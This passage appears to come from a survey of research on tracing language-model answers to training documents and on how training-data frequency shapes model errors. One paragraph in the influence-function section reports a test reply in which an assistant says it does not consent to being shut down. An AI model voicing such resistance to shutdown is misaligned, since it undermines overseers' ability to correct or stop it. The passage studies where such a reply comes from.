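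Chang and colleagues' model correctly completed the sentence "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa". Their method searched the whole training corpus for the passage that most influenced this answer. The top result was about another man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, and did not state where Shumye died. Chang and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model has learned no facts about the person and bases its answer on statistical associations, such as those between names and nationalities.

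Influence is the effect that a training document had on an output. The passage about Mariam had some influence on the model's answer, so a developer who wants to know why the model gave that answer needs the passage. Source attribution calls for a document that supports the claim, such as an obituary of Shumye, which a reader needs to check the answer. The obituary would be a good source even if the model had never trained on it and it therefore had no influence.

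### Training a model to cite

Most assistants that cite sources search for documents while answering. The alternative is to train a model to name documents from its own training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. They created 100,000 short documents, each mixing facts about two to four invented people, and no fact appeared in more than one document. Each document had an identifier made from pieces of the people's surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".

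The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on all the documents with their identifiers. They then trained it to answer questions and cite identifiers for half of the documents, and tested it on the other half. When the identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first-choice identifier was right for 47.3% of these answers. The system only allowed identifiers that existed, so the model could cite the wrong document but could not invent one.

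Placing the identifier only once, at the start or end of the document, worked poorly. When it came at the end, the model learned to predict it from the whole document, but in the test the model had to predict it from a single fact. One remedy was to have the model recite the rest of the document after its answer and then give the identifier. This made answers longer, but it worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text less than repeating the identifier did. Repeating the identifier also added about 80% to the training text.

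The model did not learn to cite unless the corpus also contained copies of each document with the sentences in a different order. Allen-Zhu and Li had already shown, using biographies, that a network needs to see a fact in varied contexts before it can use it. Shuffling may also help for a reason specific to citation. If an identifier follows every sentence, the model has to infer it only the first time and can copy it after that. Shuffling puts different facts first, so the model has to infer the identifier from more of them. Copying facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations, perhaps because it tied each fact to several identifiers.

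Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved from invented biographies to real text. They used Wikipedia, general web pages and scientific papers, along with fictional documents written after the model's original training. They identified each document by its title. Another language model wrote two kinds of exercises. Source-to-fact exercises named a title and asked about the document's contents. Fact-to-source exercises asked for an answer that combined several documents and cited a title for each statement. The table shows the share of Qwen-2.5-7B's citations that were correct.

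| Documents behind the questions | No further pretraining | Title appended | Source to fact | Fact to source | Both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 26.7% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| Web pages | 5.9% | 8.9% | 18.6% | 28.0% | 29.3% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 23.6% | 30.8% | 32.6% |
| New fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 12.6% | 21.6% | 24.4% |

The largest gain over simply appending titles was 30.2 percentage points, on scientific papers, where about two thirds of the citations were still wrong. The test may somewhat understate accuracy on the papers and fictional documents, because it accepted only one document per question when others might also support the answer. Wikipedia scores were fairly high from the start because its titles are mostly names of people and things, which a model can often guess from the question.

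The exercises made the training text about seven times larger, but volume alone does not seem to explain the gain. In a separate test on the fictional documents, repeating the original text more often did not help the model cite sources for its own answers. After answering a question, it named the right title only 6.0% of the time, down from 7.8%, although when given the full text it could name the title of 74.6% of documents, up from 27.0%. The model trained in both directions scored 54.2% and 95.2% on these two tasks. Rephrasing the facts without citation exercises also worked less well than the exercises did.

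Huang and colleagues checked whether the model was guessing titles that sounded right. They ranked all 6,822 titles by their similarity to each question and answer, and the correct title came 208th on average. Where the correct title was hardest to guess, 40% of the citations were still correct, compared with 55.9% where it was easiest. The model had therefore learned real links between facts and titles. A model can answer well without learning such links. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 93.0% for its answers about the scientific papers and 0% for its citations, though it had to write titles freely, while the Qwen models chose from a list.

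These methods train a model to attribute a fact to a document that supports it, but they do not ensure that the model learned the fact from that document. The model predicts the title after giving its answer. In Khalifa and colleagues' corpus, each fact occurs in only one document, so a correct citation also identifies where the model learned it. In ordinary text, a fact may appear on hundreds of pages, and the model could correctly cite one that had little influence on it.

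*DebugLM* (2026) describes a coarser version in which a model tags each response with the dataset it draws on, rather than a specific document. This could help a developer find which part of the training data caused a fault, but a reader could not use it to check a claim.

### Showing the model each document's address

A simpler change is to put the address in front of each training document. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, did this with domain names such as en.wikipedia.org for the first 90% of pretraining. For the last 10% they used plain text, so that the model would also work without addresses. They computed the loss only on the document:

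$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln P(w_t\mid \text{address},w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

In this training, the address serves only as context, so the model never learns to predict it. Citing requires predicting an address from a claim, which the loss doesn't train. Huang and colleagues also note that such training does not teach a model to cite. Similarly, Coda-Forno and colleagues' networks could not produce a word that had served only as context.

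Adding addresses did make training more efficient. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens with addresses, matched the average score of one trained on 240 billion tokens without them. To find out why, Gao and colleagues tried other labels.

| Label in front of each document | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Domain name | 56.7% |
| Full address | 56.8% |
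| Ending only, such as "org" | 56.2% |
| Random code for each domain | 56.7% |
| Short topic written by another model | 56.6% |

A meaningless code worked as well as the real domain name, so the benefit came from marking which documents belong together, not from the name's reputation. However, the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run.

Web addresses can also steer the model after training. With no examples in the prompt, the model answered 54.7% of questions correctly on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. This rose to 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and fell to 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, helped too. The address affects what kind of text the model produces, much like Joshi and colleagues' personas,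 and the answer need not come from the named site.

Later results differ on which labels help. Fan and colleagues found that web addresses sped up training but that quality scores and broad topic labels gave no clear benefit. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that full addresses did better than domains alone, while Gao and colleagues found little difference between them. It also reports that models trained with finer labels represented a document's topic better, which may help explain why the specific topics in Gao and colleagues' test worked and the broad ones did not.

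Training with labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used text generated from artificial grammars, so the researchers knew exactly what each label revealed. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, and they outperformed models trained without labels only when the prompt was long enough. Fan and colleagues also saw gains only with longer prompts. Labels may therefore help least when a model is asked a short question with no address attached.

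### Learning which sources to trust

A model might learn to rely more on some sources than others even if it can't name them. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, an open next-token model with 2.8 billion parameters. They gave famous people made-up aliases and trained the model on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", in which "xyz" is the alias and "qwerty" is a random tag that stands for a source. They also trained it on questions and answers that used the aliases, such as a pair stating that xyz was a queen.

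One tag marked reliable definitions, which always agreed with the answers, and another marked unreliable ones, which never did. In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. All of these definitions were true, but some carried the reliable tag and others the unreliable one. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded learning more from those definitions, and the model's loss on the two kinds was almost the same.

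The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different tags and aliases. It became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with model size. It also appeared, weakly, in a small network trained from scratch on a number puzzle, so it does not depend on earlier pretraining. When the reliable tag was right only 95% of the time, the model relied on the tag more than on whether a particular definition agreed with the answers, so it could learn the occasional errors of a usually reliable source.

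One result does not fit this account. When asked to name the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. They also had no conclusive explanation for the main effect and did not test it on the kind of text that real models learn from.

They then looked for a record of the source inside the model. While the model answered a question about an alias, they used a simple classifier to predict from its internal values which tag had come with the definition. With the usual word order, the classifier did no better than chance. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definition, which suggests that word order affects what the model stores, as in the reversal curse. In the usual setup, the model had learned to rely on one source more than another without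 keeping a readable record of which source a fact came from. This could make its answers more accurate, but would not help it cite sources.

Weighing a source that the prompt names is a different ability. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes recent work in which finished models systematically preferred some named sources over others and reacted strongly to how a statement was framed. It also cites a benchmark that distinguishes misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement.

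### Estimating the influence of a document

The direct way to measure influence is to retrain the model without a document and compare the results. This is too expensive for a large model and even one document. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, instead estimated the effect with a technique from statistics. Suppose a model minimises its average loss over *N* texts, and we add one more text *z* with a small weight ε. The best parameters become

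$$\theta(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta)\right].$$

At the minimum, the slope of the expression in brackets is zero. If ε increases slightly, the parameters have to move until the slope is zero again, which gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

Here ∇*L*(*z*) is the direction in which the loss on *z* rises fastest, and the matrix *H* describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. If *f* is the logarithm of the probability of an answer, the influence of *z* on that answer is

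$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}=-\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

A text therefore has a large positive influence if the parameter changes that make it more probable also make the answer more probable, whether or not the text states the answer.

The matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so it can't be computed for a large model. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that treats each layer separately, which let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters. They scaled the scores so that adding one more copy of a text with a score of 1 to the training data would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. Adding a copy of a text with a score of 0.1 would raise the probability by about 11%.

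In the eight cases plotted for the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the most influential 1% of texts accounted for between 12% and 52% of all positive influence, depending on the question. Most of these outputs seem to have resulted from many small contributions, and for those outputs, a list of the few most influential documents would leave out most of what produced them.

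The most influential texts also changed with model size. One test used a reply in which an assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top texts shared phrases with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, learns that its crew is about to leave. The scene plausibly helped shape the reply, but it is not a source for any claim.

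A text's influence also depended on the order of its phrases. It was significant only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer, and it fell to nearly zero when the order was reversed. We would expect this from the reversal curse, and Grosse and colleagues found it in ordinary pretraining text.

Training a large network does not stop at an exact minimum of the loss, so the method's scores estimate the effect of a small change near the final parameters, which may differ from the result of retraining. The scores also miss major reorganisations of the network during training. Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the corpus, covered only some of the network's layers and left out the effects of post-training.

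### Facts and procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same technique to compare factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with simple mathematical problems. They took two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 questions of each kind.

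They then looked for the correct answer among the 500 most influential documents. For factual questions, they found it in 55% of cases with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical problems, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Gaps in the sample don't fully explain these low figures, because the researchers found steps of the solution to 13 of 20 arithmetic problems in documents outside the top 500.

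The influential documents for mathematics tended to show a method. Both models had to calculate the slope of a line through two points. For all 20 of these problems, the larger model's 100 most influential documents included one that explained the calculation in code or mathematics. The same documents were often influential for different problems of the same type, while each factual question mostly had its own set.

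Asking for the source of an answer may therefore make sense for a fact but not for a calculation, where a worked derivation is a better check. However, for 45% of the smaller model's factual questions and 70% of the larger model's, none of the 500 most influential documents stated the answer. Some documents that stated it may have been outside the sample, which held only 2.5 billion tokens. Ruis and colleagues say a full search might also find influential documents containing the answers to the mathematical problems, though they consider this unlikely. Like Grosse and colleagues, they ignored the effects of fine-tuning.

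### Why influential documents often do not state the fact

Chang and colleagues avoided the sampling problem by searching their model's entire training corpus. Using 5,415 facts, they compared three ways of finding passages. BM25 is a standard keyword search that gives more weight to rare words. Gecko compares passages by meaning. TrackStar, their own method, estimates influence with a formula similar to the one Grosse and colleagues used.

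To measure influence separately, the researchers gave the finished model one extra training step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Another language model judged whether each passage stated the fact.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank of the first supporting passage | Average change in the answer's probability |
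|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Keyword search, which doesn't use the model, was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect on the model. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%.

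Many influential passages seem to have worked by making an answer more likely in general. About 62% contained at least part of the answer's name, and a passage that often mentions Addis Ababa may make the model more likely to complete any similar sentence with it. Others shared only part of the subject's name, as with Shumye. Some allowed an inference, such as a passage that gave a man's birthplace as Amsterdam when the question asked for his native language. A few were plainly irrelevant, such as a podcast advertisement that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

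The researchers' method may widen the gap, because it measures a passage's influence by what one more training step on it would change at the end of training. If the model already knows a fact well, another statement of it changes little, even if similar statements originally taught the model the fact. Chang and colleagues suspect that this affects the most common facts. They also found that more of the influential passages stated the fact as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in current models.

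For 1,592 questions that the model got wrong, the researchers searched for the passages that most influenced the wrong answer. At least one of the ten most influential passages stated the model's answer in only 28.5% of cases, and many of these answers were acceptable alternatives. For example, the model answered that Victoria Park is in the United Kingdom when the dataset expected Australia, but both countries have a Victoria Park. Most wrong answers therefore seem to be guesses from partial matches rather than repetitions of a false sentence. The judging model made errors in more than a tenth of cases, too few to reverse the result.

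The number of candidates searched greatly affects scores in such tests. An earlier method, *TRAK* (2023), used a benchmark in which a model learned new facts through masked language modelling. Chang and colleagues applied their own version of the method to a next-token model and obtained a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact, but only 0.001 with 19.6 million candidate sentences.

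Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) study source attribution directly in *DataDignity*. They trained nine open models on invented encyclopedia articles, then ranked the articles by how well they supported each model response. The collection included decoys on the same topic with the crucial facts removed. Their ranking method placed the right documents in its top ten 52.2% of the time on average, compared with 37.3% for the best existing search method. Topical similarity is therefore a poor guide to whether a document supports a response. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of tracing influence is to explain what a model learned from its data, and that developers should judge the methods by whether they improve pretraining decisions.

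### Finding the same words

A third approach looks for exact matches between an output and the training text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool that does this across trillions of training tokens. It works with the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public.

The tool uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase and repeats. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps. The tool looks for maximal matching spans, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines as passages of the output that occur word for word in the training data, contain no broken words or sentence breaks, and are not part of a longer match.

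A match proves that the words were in the corpus, but not that they caused the output. If a model wrote that Shumye "died in the city of Addis Ababa", the phrase might match an article about someone else or a sentence that denies the claim. OLMoTrace also merges all overlapping matches, so it can mark a passage that never occurs as a whole in the corpus, according to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026). That paper presents a successor, SimpleTrace, which merges matches only if the combined passage occurs in the corpus too.

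Small changes in wording can hide a text's true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token fragments, which rarely contained a changed name. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, the changes broke the match into short pieces found in many programs, and the true source no longer ranked first.

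A model's conclusion may have no useful match in the training text even when the words around it do. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model's answers to moral questions back to training text. Of the tokens that matched, 86% were in the model's intermediate reasoning and only about 1% in its decision. The low share is unsurprising, since a decision is presumably much shorter than the reasoning, but it means the matches provide little evidence of where the judgement came from.

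### What a reader could verify

These methods produce different kinds of evidence, and most of them require access that the public does not have to leading commercial models.

| Method | What a reader could verify | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Citation learned in training | Whether the cited document exists and supports the claim | Whether the model learned the claim there |
| Dataset tag | Whether the named dataset contains relevant material | Which document supports the claim |
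| Address shown in training or in the prompt | Whether a different address changes the answer | Where the answer came from |
| Learned trust in sources | Whether new statements from one source affect answers more | Which source a given answer relied on |
| Influence score | With the model and its data, whether more training on a document changes the answer | Whether the document states the claim |
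| Search for supporting documents | Whether the training text contains a statement of the claim | Whether that statement affected the answer |
| Exact match | Whether the same words occur in the training text | Whether they caused the answer, or support it in context |

Influence and source attribution are most informative together. For example, an obituary could confirm that Shumye died in Addis Ababa. But if the documents that most influenced the model's answer contain only his first name, the correct answer was probably a guess, and the model's answer about the next person with an Ethiopian name deserves less trust.

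## How errors follow the frequencies of the training text

To find which facts a model is likely to get wrong, researchers can take thousands of questions, count how many training documents cover each one, and compare the counts with the model's accuracy. This method can't establish where a particular answer came from, but tracing a single answer back to its documents is slow and often inconclusive.

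### Counting the documents behind a fact

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the first large counts of training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. The questions came from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found these documents with an entity linker, a program that matches different names for the same person or place to a single entry. Processing the 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks.

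A document can mention both Dante and Florence without stating that Dante was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained some relevant information, and the rest weren't useful. Counting the documents that mention both names is therefore a noisy measure, but simpler counts did worse. Among questions whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, counting either name alone no longer predicted accuracy.

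The largest model tested was BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 25% for questions with about ten relevant documents to over 55% for those with about 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, so doubling the number of documents would add only about three points. Larger models did better at every document count, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need a quadrillion parameters or more to do well on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They extrapolated from a few model families of that time, so the estimate is a poor forecast for later models trained on more text.

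To check whether questions about obscure facts are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues measured how well people answered the Natural Questions items. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents. But they had a Wikipedia page in front of them, so this shows only that those questions were not harder to understand. Models given the relevant paragraph showed the same trend. Even three paragraphs found by keyword search raised the models' accuracy, especially on rare facts.

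Retraining provides the strongest evidence that having more relevant documents in the training text makes a model more accurate. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web pages. They then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had had many relevant documents, but both did similarly poorly on questions that had had few.

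The researchers deleted all of those documents at once, so the experiment shows that the models needed them but not how accuracy depends on their number. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps. A control model trained without a random 30% of the text would have separated the effect of losing those documents from the effect of less training.

### The pattern in fully open models

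Later models with public training text show much the same pattern. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the post-trained versions of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, on questions about entities (people, places, things and concepts). It compared frequently mentioned entities with those whose names appear exactly once in the corpus. Another model wrote a multiple-choice question from a training passage about each entity, and random guessing would score 25%.

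| OLMo 2 model | Frequent entities | Entities that appear once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

Entities that appear once are the closest real counterpart to the facts in the singleton theorem, and the models clearly learned something about many of them. If we assume that a model picks an option at random whenever it hasn't learned the answer, the largest model had learned about 58% of these answers and the smallest about 38%. These figures are probably too high, since a model can often rule out an implausible option. Producing the answer without any options would be harder.

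Ye and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal values. For the 7-billion-parameter model and entities that appear once, the classifier scored 84%, while the model answered 54% of the questions correctly. They conclude that the model knows many rare facts that it doesn't express. But separating right answers from wrong ones is a different task from answering, so the gap does not measure how many facts the model stores but fails to express.

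Two other studies of open models also found that models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in the training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) grouped questions by how many verified documents in the training corpus of nanochat, a small open model, contained the answer. Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on those with one to five. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined an earlier OLMo model at six points in its training. The frequency of a fact strongly predicted whether the model could recall it, across languages and from early in pretraining.

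These are correlations, and frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. Facts that appear in thousands of documents usually concern famous people and popular topics. They also tend to appear in many wordings and in both directions ("A is B" and "B is A"). Using invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li showed that varied wording can matter more than repetition, so variety may account for part of the apparent effect of frequency.

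For most commercial models, people outside the company can't count how often a fact appears in the training text, so researchers use counts from a public corpus instead. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), for example, tests whether counts from OLMo's corpus are a reliable guide to Llama and Qwen models. Kandpal and colleagues provide some support for this approach. When they ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five public corpora, the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. However, public counts don't include text that a company has added from private sources or written specially for training.

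### When frequency stands in for an answer

A name's high frequency in the training text can also lead a model to the wrong answer. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France appears about 211 million times in OLMo 2's training text and Brazil about 67 million times, so a model that picks the more frequent name will be wrong. The shortcut is still useful, because countries that are mentioned more often tend to be larger.

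The researchers trained small networks on ordinary text mixed with some correctly solved comparisons of which country is larger. At first the networks mostly chose the country whose name had appeared more often. Later they favoured the name that came first or last in the question. They began to choose the larger country only after that, and only if the solved comparisons made up at least 0.1% of the training text. With 0.01%, they continued to choose by position.

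Chan and colleagues then changed the frequencies. In natural text, a few countries account for most of the mentions. When the researchers selected text that mentioned countries about equally often, the early preference for familiar names became much weaker, and the networks learned the real comparison sooner. This is more direct evidence of cause than a correlation, but selecting text that mentions Madagascar as often as the United States also changes the topics it covers, and the researchers could not hold these fixed.

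At the earliest saved checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained only on natural text, frequency best predicted the model's choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions in which the model had to choose the smaller item, where the familiar name is usually wrong. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models eventually learned to compare countries by area, but the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models did not. The early phase resembles Liu and colleagues' example of the red and blue shoes.

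### Accepting an inference because its conclusion is familiar

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models judge an inference by its logic or by whether they already rate its conclusion as true. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The researchers replaced the original premises with random ones in this way, and found in a manual check that only about 10% of the conclusions still followed.

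McKenna and colleagues also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. A model that answered "true" was about twice as likely to wrongly label the conclusion as following from the random premise. The ratio was 1.9 for Meta's LLaMA-65B, 2.0 for Google's PaLM-540B and 2.2 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers call this attestation bias, because they take a "true" answer as a sign that the model's training text attests the conclusion, but they did not search the training text to check. LLaMA and PaLM had no post-training, so the bias can't have started there.

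Names seem to trigger the memory. GPT-3.5 accepted 92.3% of valid inferences with their original names. When the researchers replaced the names but kept the logic, it accepted 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. The other two models also did worst with common names. Having learned a lot about a person or place may thus help a model recall facts about it but make it harder for the model to follow a new statement about it.

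A second bias depended on the frequency of the verbs. Specific words are usually rarer than general ones, and inferences often go from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run". With random premises and placeholders such as "location X" for names, the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false inference if the verb in its premise was rarer than the verb in its conclusion. The frequencies came from Google's counts of words in books, which only approximate the models' training text.

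These biases can make a model look better at reasoning than it is. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on inferences where attestation favored the right answer and 10.8 where it favored the wrong one. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge made little difference. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) therefore tries to use the attestation bias by having a model generate factual variants of a question and combining its answers.

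*MemoReason* (2026), a more recent test, found no clear effect of name frequency on reading. It replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much accuracy OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, lost on questions about the documents. If frequent names gave the model better access to remembered facts, replacing them should have reduced accuracy more than replacing rare names. The correlation between name frequency and accuracy loss was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. However, the test averaged frequency over all the names in a document, which is a crude measure, and its questions differed from McKenna and colleagues' single-sentence inferences.

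### A cipher and the pull of likely sentences

Decoding a simple cipher needs no knowledge of the world, and the right answer doesn't depend on how common it is. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) therefore used ciphers to test whether models still prefer likely text. In the cipher called rot-13, each letter moves 13 places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z, so "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Given a coded sentence that ended with "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own", which is more likely in that phrase.

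Bayes' rule shows how this can happen:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the coded text fits a candidate answer, and the second measures how likely that answer is as ordinary English. Suppose an imperfect decoder gives "bjy" a probability of 90% if the word is "owl" and 2% if it is "own", and that after "a bridge of their" the word "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl". Multiplying the two factors gives a ratio of 0.9 to 20 between "owl" and "own", so "owl" gets about 4% of the probability. A perfect decoder would give "bjy" zero probability if the word were "own", so the likelihood of the English would no longer matter. The formula can describe a model's errors even if the model doesn't calculate this way.

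For the main test, the researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to make very unlikely sentences. Given the sentences in code, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the originals and 13% of the shuffled ones. The coded inputs looked about equally unlikely, so the difference came from how likely the output was. When asked to put a reversed sentence back in order, GPT-4 was right 97% of the time if the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time if it was a jumble.

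The frequency of the task also affected accuracy. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of one letter, 76% with three and at least 50% with thirteen, but only 2% with two. One, three and thirteen are the most common shifts in C4. Thirteen is by far the most common, however, so frequency in C4 doesn't explain why GPT-4 did better with one and three. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's undisclosed training text may differ from C4. With rare shifts, the model sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the input, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

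GPT-4 put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time, and C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as the reverse. C4 mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%, so a general difficulty with going backwards does not explain the gap for words.

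In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tasks. On the cipher, it scored 92% for the most likely sentences and 47% for the least likely. It also used more reasoning tokens on the unlikely ones. The effect of task frequency nearly disappeared, except when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order when all the words began with the same letter.

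*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar dependence in GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason in this way. Its accuracy held steady over the first three letters of a message only when the shift was three and the text was English. These results are from older models, and a system that can run a short program would avoid the problem. The results are still good evidence that the bias toward likely text persisted through several kinds of later training.

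### Knowing the facts and still choosing wrongly

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models make mistakes of this kind about facts they otherwise get right. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people and adds one fact that rules out one of them. In a simple illustration, the question is whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity was Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The researchers also asked about the deciding fact separately for each candidate, to check whether the model got it right. None of the models could search the web.

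| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong answers | Wrong when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53.0% |
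| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80.4% |

In six of the eight settings, more than half of the model's errors came in cases where it had answered both separate questions correctly. Gemini's shares were high partly because it answered both correctly about 97% of the time. It had also helped to write the questions, so its low error rate is hard to compare with the others. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six settings produced no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could compare the candidates but often failed to recall the right fact when the prompt didn't supply it.

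Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequencies in the training text. In their mathematical model, a prompt activates two associations, a correct one and a more frequent shortcut, and the language model follows the shortcut if it was common enough in pretraining. The proof assumes that nothing in the prompt changes the relative weight of the two. But the decisive fact is in the prompt to change that weight, so the theorem mainly describes a model that ignores the fact, and doesn't explain why a model would. In an extension, the fact has a limited effect, which a large enough difference in frequency can still outweigh.

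The training text of these models is not public, so the researchers couldn't measure those frequencies. They measured fame instead, using the length, page views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia article. In every setting, models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would happen if they simply preferred famous names. With little reasoning, Claude's error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. One possible reason is that models know more about famous people and can rule them out more easily, as Kandpal and colleagues' results would suggest. Hu and colleagues think the models' shortcuts are more specific than a preference for fame, such as a link between a scientist and a particular award or university.

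They also wrote 500 questions about everyday choices. In the example that motivated the set, someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Error rates on the 500 questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning. The model needs no obscure fact to answer correctly, and the prompt contains the decisive condition. The models probably rely on the common advice to walk short distances, but again nobody has counted how often that advice appears in the training text.

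### Facts too obvious to write down

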